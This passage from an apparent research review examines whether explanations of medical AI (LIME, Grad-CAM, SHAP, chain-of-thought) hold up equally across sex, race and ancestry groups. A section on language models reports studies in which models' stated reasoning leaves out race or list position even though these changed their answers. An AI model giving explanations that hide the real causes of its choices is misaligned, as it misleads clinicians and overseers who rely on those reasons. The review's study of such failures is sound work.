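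The simulation does not show that small numbers are harmless. With 14,000 people in the training data, a 5% share is 700 people, many more than the 84 intensive-care stays of Native American patients in the database from 208 US hospitals. Mhasawade and colleagues also varied group size and concept shift separately, but a minority group in medicine may be both small and different. LIME could then have perfect fidelity to a model that never learned the group's pattern.

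The results on real data were less clear. In the income data, raising men's share of the training set from 5% to 50% reduced the gap by 1 to 2.4 points for the logistic regressions and by less than 1 point for the networks. Adding sex as an input made the network's gap slightly larger (7.8 points instead of 6.7), although it had made the gap much smaller in the simulated concept shift. The study tested only LIME and used no medical data, so it identifies possible causes but doesn't show which occur in hospitals.

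### Later evidence from clinical data

No one appears to have directly replicated the MIMIC audit on small ethnic groups in 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* by Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), who used data that include kidney injury in MIMIC-III and heart disease. They tested whether adding personal attributes such as sex or race to a model improves its explanations for every group. To measure sufficiency, they kept only the features that the explanation ranked highest and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. For another measure, they removed those features and checked whether the prediction changed.

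They proved that a model with personal attributes can be exactly as accurate in every group as one without them, yet have better explanations for some groups and worse ones for others. They illustrate a related result with a model that detects pneumonia perfectly from chest X-ray findings. Adding the white blood cell count can't improve its accuracy, but the model may now rely partly on each input, so the explanation no longer identifies a single decisive one. A hospital that checked only accuracy would miss this change. By contrast, *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) found that in diabetic eye screening, attribution patterns were similar across ethnic groups despite larger differences in performance.

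Cornelis and colleagues also show that some datasets are too small for any statistical test to establish whether personal attributes help or harm a group's explanations. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so five attributes would split 2,000 test patients into 32 groups averaging about 62 patients each.

The same limit applies to fidelity gaps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 95% to 90%, a study needs about 430 patients per group, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. For a fall from 95% to 93%, which is closer to the differences in MIMIC, it needs about 2,200 per group.

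## Do image and language models use the same evidence in every patient group?

The fidelity audits used tables in which sex or race was a column that researchers could include or leave out. Images and clinical notes often have no such column, but a model may still infer a patient's sex, age or race from them. If the model uses that information, no bar or coloured region in the explanation will be labelled as sex, age or race. The explanations for two groups can therefore look similar even when the model treats the groups differently.

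### Why a saliency map can miss a demographic cue

A saliency map gives each place in an image a single number, but a network can detect many patterns in the same place. One patch of a chest X-ray might show signs of pneumonia and signs of the patient's age. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted feature maps at each position, so two networks could produce the same heatmap even if one relied on signs of pneumonia and the other on signs of age.

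A cue spread over the whole image is even harder to see. Many networks average each feature map over the image before they compute the class score. In those networks, the weighted feature maps add up to the score, apart from a constant $b$:

$$y^c = b + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

In an invented example, the map has 196 cells. A tumour adds 0.5 to the score in each of two cells, or 1.0 in total. A pattern linked to the patient's sex adds 0.01 in every cell, or 1.96 in total. The pattern contributes almost twice as much to the score as the tumour. But a cell with only the pattern is about 2% as bright as a cell with the tumour, so a doctor would see one bright spot where the tumour is.

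If the pattern instead lowers the score by 0.01 per cell, it disappears almost completely from the map, because Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero. The network could therefore miss a woman's cancer because of her sex, and the map would still show a bright spot on the tumour. Popoola and Sheppard argue more generally that explanations computed after training cannot guarantee that a model reasons the same way about every group.

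### Do medical images contain demographic cues?

Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, trained models to predict sex, age group and self-reported race from 1.3 million microscope slides. The slides came from 257,322 patients of one New York health system and covered 25 organs. The average AUC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. The AUC varied widely between organs. For sex, it was 0.97 in stomach tissue and 0.59 in pancreatic tissue.

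Unequal group sizes explain little of this. When Chen and colleagues balanced the groups in training, the average AUC fell by only 0.006 for sex, 0.007 for age and 0.018 for race. Differences in disease may explain more. In a version that balanced the groups among patients with similar diagnoses, the AUC for sex in stomach tissue was 0.865, although its training also differed in other ways.

In radiology, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict self-reported race from scans, a task generally thought impossible for human experts. No single image characteristic examined in the study could explain this ability. In brain scans, *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) traced most of the information about age, sex and race to anatomy rather than image contrast. Such a cue may well have no single location for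 a heatmap to mark.

A network that contains information about race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested this with 230,697 chest X-rays from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC. Foundation models are large pretrained networks that turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which simpler models can then use. For each patient characteristic $a$, they estimated the part $\hat X(a)$ of the embedding $X$ that a linear regression could predict from $a$, and subtracted it. They then retrained a simple classifier of X-ray findings and measured how much worse it became:

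$$\text{dependence} = \mathrm{AUC}(X) - \mathrm{AUC}\bigl(X - \hat X(a)\bigr)$$

| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the embedding | Loss of AUC for X-ray findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The embeddings contained a lot of information about sex and race, but the classifiers barely depended on it. Even so, their AUC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average. The test covers only linear use of this information. After the subtraction, a more flexible network could still predict sex (AUC 0.97) and race (AUC 0.91).

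Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, found larger effects. Removing age and sex together from the embeddings of six foundation models made disease predictions worse in all 12 combinations of model and task, by as much as 0.09 in AUC for glaucoma. This may be because the classifier uses old age as a shortcut to a diagnosis of glaucoma, in which case it could wrongly flag healthy older people. Or glaucoma and ageing may change the optic disc in similar ways, so removing age also removes real signs of disease.

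To separate these explanations, Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where possible, the same sex. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis within these pairs, so removing them should cause no loss if they were only shortcuts. In every combination, the loss disappeared or fell below 0.005, the smallest loss the test could detect. The evidence is weakest for the glaucoma dataset with the largest losses, because it had only 79 pairs and they could be matched only on age.

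The two studies are compatible. Kim and colleagues found that the strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding, measured by the odds ratio, explained about half of the variation in dependence. In the glaucoma dataset, the healthy people were younger than the patients, which made age a useful shortcut. The same foundation model could therefore support a classifier that relies on age in one dataset and hardly uses it in another. In the glaucoma dataset, further training of one model left its AUC unchanged but nearly doubled the correlation between age and the glaucoma score among healthy eyes. An auditor can check that correlation without seeing the model's internals.

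### Similar maps, unequal sensitivity

*Beyond Predictive Fairness* compared saliency maps between ethnic groups in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The data were 90,595 photographs from EyePACS, a telemedicine screening system. The study trained a network on 70% of the photographs to distinguish healthy eyes from eyes with any stage of the disease, and tested it on 15%. It then made the maps with Score-CAM and SmoothGradCAM++, two methods related to Grad-CAM.

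Its explanation consistency score (ECS) measures how similar two groups' average maps are. The calculation rescales each map so that its cells add up to 1, giving $\tilde A(x)$, averages these maps over the images $D_g$ of group $g$, and compares the averages:

$$\mu_g = \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{x \in D_g}\tilde A(x), \qquad \mathrm{ECS}(g_1,g_2) = 1 - \mathrm{JS}(\mu_{g_1}\,\|\,\mu_{g_2})$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $M = (P+Q)/2$ as the midpoint of two distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is

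$$\mathrm{JS}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that do not overlap, so an ECS of 1 means the average maps are identical. The last column below gives each group's average ECS with the other four groups, using Score-CAM.

| Group | Images | Share with disease | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | ECS |
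|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 53,960 | 21.9% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Caucasian | 9,542 | 18.1% | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| African descent | 5,097 | 29.4% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Asian | 3,995 | 16.5% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Indian origin | 3,341 | 45.5% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The remaining images came from smaller groups or from patients with no recorded ethnicity. Sensitivity differed by 23 percentage points, while the ECS stayed between 0.89 and 0.92 (0.85 and 0.88 with SmoothGradCAM++). The smallest group had the best sensitivity, so the number of images did not determine how well the network worked. Groups with higher sensitivity tended to have a slightly lower ECS (rank correlation −0.80), but five groups are too few to establish a relationship.

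The ECS supports the claim that the groups' average maps had similar shapes, which is narrower than the study's conclusion that the network relied on broadly similar visual evidence in all groups. Rescaling every map to add up to 1 discards the strength of the evidence. If the network responded to the same lesions half as strongly in one group, it would miss more disease there, but the ECS would still be 1. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) proposes a training penalty on attribution differences and shows why strength matters. When the final layer is linear, the gap in average scores between groups with the same outcome equals the sum of their attribution differences.

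Averaging also hides differences between patients. Suppose half of the maps in one group highlight only the upper retina and half only the lower retina, while every map in another group highlights both equally. The two averages are identical and the ECS is 1, even though no map from the first group resembles any from the second. In the study, individual Score-CAM maps had a similarity of only 0.53 to 0.57 with their own group's average. The study also does not report the ECS between two random halves of the same group, so it is hard to tell whether 0.89 is high.

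The maps were also coarse, with 16 by 16 cells for a 512 by 512 pixel image. The comparison included only images that the network classified correctly, so the ECS does not cover the missed cases that create the sensitivity gap. The network missed about 46 of every 100 diseased eyes in Caucasian patients and 23 of every 100 in patients of Indian origin.

The study also compared eyes with the same severity of disease. For the mildest grade, the ECS ranged from 0.79 in Asian patients to 0.87 in Latin American patients. But the test set would have held only about 48 photographs of Asian patients with that grade, and the study then excluded those the network missed. Averages of so few maps vary more by chance, so they look less alike.

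Severity may explain part of the sensitivity gap. Only 31% of the diseased eyes in the Indian-origin group had the mildest grade, compared with 46% to 50% in the other groups, and mild disease is harder to see. But severity cannot explain why sensitivity was 14 points higher in Asian than in Caucasian patients, because those two groups had similar shares of mild disease. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes such differences to the use of one decision threshold for every group. The lower specificity in the Indian-origin group would fit that explanation, but the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, also varied from 0.83 to 0.92.

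### Comparing maps with the disease itself

Researchers need to know where the disease is to tell whether one group's maps are worse or just different. *Auditing Fairness and Explainability in Chest X-Ray Image Classifiers* (Bel Bordes and Perotti, 2024) used a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the disease on only 984 of the 112,120 images. Bel Bordes and Perotti evaluated four attribution methods on 574 correctly detected findings. The methods' accuracy was consistent across sexes and age bands, but they warn that the small number of boxes gave the comparison little statistical power.

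Bel Bordes and Perotti also tried two measures that need no boxes. The first masks random pixels and checks whether the prediction changes in line with those pixels' scores, but its results had no visible relationship to accuracy against the boxes. The second blacks out pixels from most to least important and records how quickly the predicted probability falls. In some cases the probability fell in much the same way when they blacked out regions in random order. They therefore could not extend the comparison to two other chest X-ray datasets, including the only one of the three that recorded race.

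*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) compared Grad-CAM maps for dense and non-dense breasts, using 1,345 mammogram images from 751 patients, with every cancer outlined. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, so it can hide them. The brightest point of the map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of images of non-dense breasts.

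Jaheen also used a measure that allows for the size of the lesion. If the lesion $M$ receives a share $E$ of the total saliency in the breast $B$, the measure is

$$\lambda = \log_2\frac{E/|M|}{(1-E)/|B \setminus M|}$$

where the vertical bars denote area. A lesion that fills 2% of the breast and receives 10% of the saliency is about 5.4 times as bright as its surroundings, so $\lambda$ is 2.4 bits. A map with no information scores zero for a lesion of any size. (The study adds a small correction so that $\lambda$ stays finite when the lesion receives no saliency.) The table gives results for dense minus non-dense breasts.

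| Method | Hits per 100 cancers | Hits, adjusted | $\lambda$ in bits | $\lambda$, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Occlusion blurs one part of the image at a time and records how much the cancer score falls. The adjustment compares similar lesions in similar images. It removed about half or more of most gaps, mainly because 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 31.8% in other breasts. All three methods located calcifications less well than solid lumps. After correction for multiple tests, the occlusion gap of −0.56 was the only significant one in the table's adjusted columns, and it lost significance when the adjustment could differ between methods.

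Jaheen then checked whether the networks used the cancers by replacing each lesion with an imitation of the surrounding tissue. The cancer score fell less in dense breasts, even after adjustment (a difference of −0.24 in log-odds, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to −0.02). Some of the poorer maps may therefore accurately show that the networks relied less on the cancer, but a measure of location alone would wrongly count them as faulty explanations.

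The same problem affects comparisons between men and women. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, tested a pneumonia detector on 1,000 X-rays, half from men and half from women, with pneumonia present in half of each group. On average, 64.7% of the Grad-CAM activation lay inside the lungs for men and 60.8% for women, a difference of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.4). The model gave false alarms for 73 of the 250 women without pneumonia and 55 of the 250 men without it.

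This could mean that the detector used something outside the lungs more often in women. Haupt and colleagues call it a hypothesis because Grad-CAM's coarse maps often spill over the edges of organs, and the share of activation inside the lungs doesn't measure how much of the decision was based on them. The share also depends on how much of the image the lungs fill, so if women's lungs take up less of the X-ray, even an uninformative map would put a smaller share inside them.

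### Do corrections for class imbalance improve the maps?

These comparisons concern patient groups. Khakzar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Handling Data Imbalance on Learned Features*, studied rare diseases instead. They trained two types of network on the NIH chest X-rays with four loss functions, which determine how heavily each mistake counts in training. All four have the form

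$$-\sum_i \bigl[w_+\,y_i\log p_i + w_-\,(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an image with the disease and $p_i$ is the predicted probability. In ordinary training both weights are 1. Weighted training sets $w_+$ to the share of images without the disease and $w_-$ to the share with it, so for a disease in 1% of images, each diseased image counts 99 times as much as a healthy one. The other two are versions of focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently.

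The four versions had similar AUCs, but their maps differed. With the corrections, the highlighted regions covered more of the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease, and also more healthy tissue outside them. Khakzar and colleagues interpret the extra coverage as better alignment with the disease, but a map that highlights a larger area will usually cover more of both. A measure such as $\lambda$, which compares the lesion's brightness with that of its surroundings, would help to distinguish better alignment from a larger highlighted area.

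The researchers also counted the internal feature maps that responded inside the boxes. For the ResNet50 network trained to recognise several diseases, the number rose from 328 with ordinary training to between 390 and 570 with the corrections. It rose in all 12 comparisons across networks and tasks, but a feature map was counted even if its response only touched the box. This is some evidence that reweighting changes what a network learns, but it doesn't show that doctors receive more accurate explanation maps.

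Later work suggests that the variety of examples matters as well as their weight. Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* that networks classifying everyday photographs based predictions of rare classes on fewer internal features, each with a stronger response. They proposed that diversity within a class is as important as the number of examples. This fits Hackstein and Bender's finding that giving the same 100 rare images more weight did not remove spurious cues. Newer studies of chest X-rays have turned from rare diseases to patient groups. When Haupt and colleagues balanced the groups in training, the AUC gap between men and women fell from 0.045 to 0.027.

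### Do language models state their real reasons?

A language model can explain its answer in words, often as a series of steps called a chain of thought. But the model generates this explanation like any other text, and it may leave out something that influenced the answer. To detect an omission, researchers must change one fact, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that fact. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) automates the last check by having a second model list the factors that an explanation presents as reasons. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changes only the patient's pronouns and compares the reasoning as well as the answers.

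Demographic details often appear to change models' answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, adding an opening sentence that described the patient as a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Of the 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from those given without that sentence. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that in earlier audits of emergency triage, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, depending on the model.

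These percentages probably overstate the influence of race and sex, because models can give different answers to the same question. Also, if a question did not open with the patient's age, the added sentence gave it as 45, even in a case about a newborn. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used another model to look for stereotypes in the explanations, but they did not test whether the explanations named the real cause of a changed answer.

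*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) used a randomised test to examine how models choose between doctors and what reasons they give. Names that suggested a woman or a Black, Hispanic or South Asian doctor raised the chance of a recommendation by one to three percentage points compared with names that suggested a White man. Being first on the list also raised the chance. The models never gave either as a reason. The test varied the doctors' demographics, not the patients', but it shows that a factor can measurably influence a model's choices without appearing in any of its explanations.

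Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for internal representations of race in two small open models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Using hospital discharge summaries of Black and white patients, they identified the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black. Its AUC was 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The feature responded to "African American" and also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

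To test its effect, they artificially strengthened the feature while the models read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. If $z_r$ is the feature's normal activity and $z_{\max}$ the strongest activity of any feature, the new activity is

$$z_r' = z_r + \alpha z_{\max}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening features for white patients changed it by −1 and +9 points. The prompt required the models to begin by stating the patient's race, and they usually wrote that the patient was Black. None of them mentioned race in their reasoning.

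The omission is clear, but the effect may not come from race alone. The feature also responds to violence and prison, so strengthening it could make a patient seem dangerous whatever their race. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found much smaller effects when it altered a model's internal activity to assign a patient's gender or race. The correct diagnosis moved by an average of 0.24 places in the model's list between male and female patients, and by 0.08 between Black and white patients. Each comparison used only one medical case.

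In a more realistic test, Ahsan and Wallace wrote the patient's race into the case and asked a yes-or-no question. The table shows how the log-odds of "yes" differed between Black and white versions of the same case. The last column shows how much the log-odds fell when the researchers switched off all the race-related features they had found.

| Question | Model | Black minus white | Fall after switching off race features |
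|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of cocaine abuse? | 2B | +0.15 | 0.8% |
| Signs of high blood pressure in pregnancy? | 2B | +0.18 | 1.1% |
| Give pain medication? | 2B | +0.17 | 0.01% |
| Signs of uterine fibroids? | 9B | +0.51 | 2.9% |
| Give pain medication? | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

A difference of 0.51 raises the odds of "yes" by about two thirds, which turns a probability of 50% into 62%. The two models had opposite biases on pain medication. Switching off the features barely changed the gaps between Black and white patients, but an instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed four of the five. For cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for white patients.

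The features were more useful in a simpler task. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model described a Black patient 88% of the time. This fell to 64% with an instruction to avoid stereotypes and to 46% with the feature switched off. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases, information about race may be spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. A feature labelled as a medical condition could then carry information about race, which someone reading only the labels would miss.

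## How do unequal ancestry and class sizes affect explanations of genomic models?

Genetic data can encode ancestry, much as a language model's features for medical conditions can encode race. Many harmless gene variants are more common in one ancestry group than in another. A model of disease risk can use these variants to infer ancestry, and an explanation of the model will then make them look like causes of the disease.

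### What the data contain

People's DNA differs at millions of places, most commonly at single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), where some people have one DNA letter and others have another. Because people inherit one copy of each chromosome from each parent, genotype data record 0, 1 or 2 copies of the less common letter at each SNP. Gene-expression data measure how active each gene is in a tissue sample, usually by counting the RNA molecules copied from it (RNA-seq). A person's genotype is nearly the same in every tissue throughout life, while expression changes with tissue, disease and treatment.

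Most of these data come from people of European ancestry. *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups* (Li and Cui, 2026) reports that they make up 83.3% of people in TCGA (a large collection of tumour data), 69.7% in TARGET (childhood cancers) and 85% in GTEx (healthy tissues). *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases* (Zhu, Ghose and colleagues, 2026) uses UK Biobank cohorts of 364,541 people of European ancestry, 4,243 of Caribbean ancestry and 3,143 of African ancestry.

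Readers often cannot tell whom a study covered. Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI*, searched the abstracts of 4,514 papers on genes, RNA, proteins and other molecular data. Only 2.7% mentioned ancestry or ethnicity. The share was 6.0% for genomics and 0.6% for gene expression. The true reporting rate is higher, because full papers may give details that abstracts omit, and the automated search tended to miss mentions.

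### How a harmless marker reaches the top of the chart

Suppose that in an invented dataset, a minority group makes up 30% of the people with a disease but only 10% of those without it, perhaps because the hospital that supplied the cases serves a different neighbourhood. A harmless marker is present in 80% of the minority group and 10% of the majority group, whether or not they are ill. A separate variant, equally common in both groups, raises the odds of disease by 30%.

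| | Cases | Controls | Weight in the model | Average absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless marker | 31% | 17% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Real risk variant | 35.8% | 30% | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The 31% is $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1$, and the 17% is $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1$. A logistic regression with these two inputs gives each one a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds ratio. For the marker, this is

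$$\log\frac{0.31/0.69}{0.17/0.83} = 0.79$$

If a share $q$ of the background patients carry a variant with weight $w$, carriers score $w(1-q)$ and everyone else scores $-wq$. When the same patients are also the ones being explained, the average absolute score is $2q(1-q)|w|$. With equal numbers of cases and controls, the harmless marker's bar is about two and a half times as long as the real risk variant's.

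Every carrier, including those in the majority group, receives a score of +0.60 for the marker. The chart describes the model correctly, but the marker has no effect on anyone's health, a problem geneticists call confounding by population structure.

With enough data, adding ancestry as an input solves the problem in this example. Ancestry receives a weight of 1.35, the marker's weight falls to zero and the risk variant's weight stays at 0.26. In practice, researchers usually add principal components, a few summary scores that capture the main patterns of ancestry in the genotypes. Zhu and colleagues gave their model six components. If the components capture ancestry only partly, markers can still receive some of the weight that belongs to ancestry. The score for ancestry also needs careful interpretation, because here it reflects only how the hospital recruited patients.

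Ordinary genetic variants contain enough information for models to predict ancestry. *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction* found that its network relied on SNPs whose frequencies differ between populations, and confirmed this with a standard measure of genetic differentiation. *SNVstory* computed SHAP values for a model with 77,402 variants and found that the most influential gene was KRTAP19-8, which encodes a keratin-associated protein. A disease model could use the same variants whenever ancestry differs between cases and controls.

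There is indirect evidence that genomic models can rank ancestry markers among the most important variants for disease. Gyawali, Le Guen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving genetic risk prediction across diverse population by disentangling ancestry representations*, argue that models of Alzheimer's risk work poorly in minority groups largely because population structure confounds them. They trained a network to separate ancestry information from disease information in a genotype, then combined its predictions with those of an ordinary model. In two cohorts, the combination had the best AUC for people of mixed ancestry, while a simpler model trained only on Europeans was slightly better for Europeans. The improvement is consistent with their argument, but it does not show how many of the top-ranked variants in the ordinary models were ancestry markers.

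*Equitable machine learning counteracts ancestral bias in precision medicine* reports that lists of disease-related genes derived from gene expression data can overfit the ancestry of the training patients. Its method, PhyloFrame, corrects for this with population genetic data, and the corrected lists were more consistent across training sets.

To avoid confounding, many studies include only one ancestry group. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (Reynolds and Pan, 2025), for example, included only white British participants in a study of height. This makes the explanation more trustworthy for that group but leaves it untested for everyone else. People within the group also still differ genetically. Li and Cui cite evidence that genomic predictions become steadily less accurate with genetic distance from the training data, even within one ancestry group,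 although another study disputes how strong the relationship is.

### Correlated variants share or swap credit

People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the variants are correlated. This correlation, called linkage disequilibrium, lets a measured SNP stand in for an unmeasured neighbour that causes the disease, but its strength can differ between populations.

Suppose an unmeasured variant raises some trait by $\beta$ per copy and has a correlation of $r$ with a measured SNP. If the two vary equally, a linear model gives the measured SNP a weight of

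$$w = \beta r$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and a correlation of 0.9 in the majority group, the SNP's weight is 0.45. If the correlation is only 0.3 in a minority group, the weight for its members should be 0.15. A model trained almost entirely on the majority therefore gives this SNP three times the weight it should have for minority carriers. Comparing them with background data from their own group changes the starting point of the chart but leaves the weight at 0.45.

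When the data include two almost identical variants, the model can rely on either one or divide the weight between them, and this may change when a developer retrains it. In *Deep interpretability for GWAS*, Sharma, Durand and colleagues (2020) trained the same network twice on the same simulated data, changing only the random seed. The two versions predicted about equally well, but their explanations identified different numbers of the SNPs that affected the trait.

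Across all of Sharma and colleagues' simulations, the ten top-ranked SNPs included 64% to 70% of the ten with real effects, so about a third of the top ten had no real effect. Correlation was probably not the only reason, because they drew the real effects from a normal distribution centred on zero. About one in five was therefore less than a quarter of a standard deviation from zero and would have been hard for any method to detect.

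The problem can be worse in organisms with stronger correlations. *Whole-Genome Phenotype Prediction with Machine Learning* (2025) warns that SHAP is for this reason prone to highlighting the wrong regions of bacterial genomes.

Removing inputs to see whether predictions get worse can cause the opposite mistake. If a neighbouring variant contains the same information, removing the variant that matters has little effect on predictions, so that variant looks unimportant. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) describes this effect for correlated genomic inputs and notes the value of scoring groups of variables together. A single score for a whole region avoids an arbitrary choice between neighbours but does not identify the cause within the region.

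Zhu and colleagues kept only the leading SNP from each block of correlated SNPs, selected using the European training data. This prevents importance from being divided among them, but the SNP that best represents a block in Europeans may represent it poorly in people of African ancestry. In their African and Caribbean cohorts, a conventional genetic risk score for type 2 diabetes had an AUC close to 0.5, or chance, while their neural network reached 0.64 and 0.68. The network also used age and sex, so its better results do not show that its SNP importance scores were valid in those groups.

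### Variants that are rare in the majority

A variant can be common in a minority group and still be rare in the dataset. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 people includes 200 from a minority group, and the variant has a frequency of 25% in that group and 0.1% in everyone else. The minority group contributes about 100 copies and the majority about 20, so the variant's frequency in the whole dataset is about 120 out of 20,000, or 0.6%.

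Many studies discard SNPs with a frequency below 1%, the threshold Sharma and colleagues used. That rule would remove this variant before training, so it could never appear in an explanation. If the developers kept it, the model would have only about 107 carriers to learn from. Most would belong to the minority group, so it would also be hard to separate the variant's effect from other differences linked to ancestry.

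When Zhu and colleagues explained predictions of eight diseases, SNPs with frequencies between 1% and 5% did not receive high scores, especially for atherosclerosis, heart attack and heart failure. They suggest that the model may not learn stable scores for these less common variants when a disease has few cases. Averaging scores across people could also contribute. If a single copy is enough to produce the full effect, a variant with a frequency of 2% has an average score less than a sixth of that of an equally harmful variant with a frequency of 30%, because fewer people carry it.

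### Whose genome is the reference?

Zhu and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both used DeepLIFT, a method related to SHAP. It compares a network's output for one person with its output for a reference genotype, and divides the difference among the inputs:

$$\sum_i C_i = f(x) - f(x^{\text{ref}})$$

Sharma and colleagues set the reference to the average number of copies of each variant, while Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype at each SNP. In both studies, the reference came from people who were almost all of white British ancestry or close to it.

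A person from another ancestry group will usually differ from such a reference at more SNPs. Suppose a linear model has by chance learned weights of +0.01 or −0.01 for thousands of variants that have no effect. If a majority patient differs from the reference by one copy at 2,000 of them and a minority patient at 4,000, the minority patient's explanation has twice as many meaningless bars. The positive and negative bars partly cancel, but their sum is still typically about 40% larger in magnitude ($\sqrt{2}$ times) for the minority patient.

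Using a reference from the patient's own group reduces this noise, but if a harmful genotype is the most common one in that group, it scores zero in everyone who has it.

### The warfarin study

Few studies directly compare gene attributions between ancestry groups. The clearest example is *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (Barmandah, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026), which studied the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies about tenfold between patients and depends partly on the genes VKORC1 and CYP2C9. People with the AA genotype at one position in VKORC1 need about half the dose of people with the GG genotype.

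The table shows average absolute SHAP values, in milligrams a week, for 356 patients. The model was trained on 1,424 others. The last row adds up all the genetic inputs, including some not listed.

| Input | All patients (356) | Asian (93) | Black (74) | Other or unspecified (189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKORC1, AA | 8.11 | 4.35 | 0.45 | 5.01 |
| VKORC1, AG | 3.91 | 2.21 | 3.14 | 4.58 |
| Age | 3.28 | 2.73 | 3.84 | 3.00 |
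| Weight | 2.04 | 0.95 | 2.41 | 1.70 |
| Genetic share of total | 64% | 57% | 32% | 63% |

For Black patients, age was the most important of the 11 inputs and the AA genotype ranked only sixth. A doctor who saw only the chart for all patients would miss this, because that chart shows the AA genotype as by far the most important input.

Barmandah and colleagues explain that they drew each group's background data from the group itself, so the scores depend on how much the genotype varies within the group. These numbers therefore do not show that the model used the genotype differently in each group. The overall value of 8.11 exceeds every group's value and is more than twice their weighted average of 3.89, which could not happen if every column used the same background data.

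If just one of the 74 Black patients had the AA genotype, and it lowered the model's predicted dose by 17 mg a week, the average absolute score would be

$$2 \times \frac{1}{74} \times \frac{73}{74} \times 17 = 0.45$$

This matches the published value. In that scenario, the model would use the genotype the same way for everyone, and the one carrier would receive a score of about −17 mg. The group's chart would hide that the genotype was decisive for that patient.

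Another explanation, from Barmandah and colleagues, is that the data lack several CYP2C9 variants that occur almost exclusively in people of African ancestry, as well as rs12777823, which has a frequency of about 25% in that population. These variants lower the dose a patient needs, but SHAP cannot score them because they are missing. The gap also matters for treatment. In a trial of 1,015 patients that Barmandah and colleagues cite, African American participants had worse control of blood clotting when doctors used genetic information from a similar panel. But missing variants in other genes do not readily explain why the score for VKORC1 is so low.

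The researchers repeated the analysis in a larger dataset with 18 ancestry labels, leaving out six labels that had fewer than ten test patients each. Age was the top input for seven of the remaining 12, which were three labels for Black patients and the Japanese, Korean and two Chinese groups. A gene was the top input for the other five. The researchers interpret this as a shift from genetic to clinical inputs that follows ancestry. But some of the differences are tiny. Among patients labelled "Black", age scored 2.766 and a VKORC1 variant scored 2.765. The VKORC1 AA genotype is also very common in East Asian people, so it varies little within those groups and would score low against background data from the same group.

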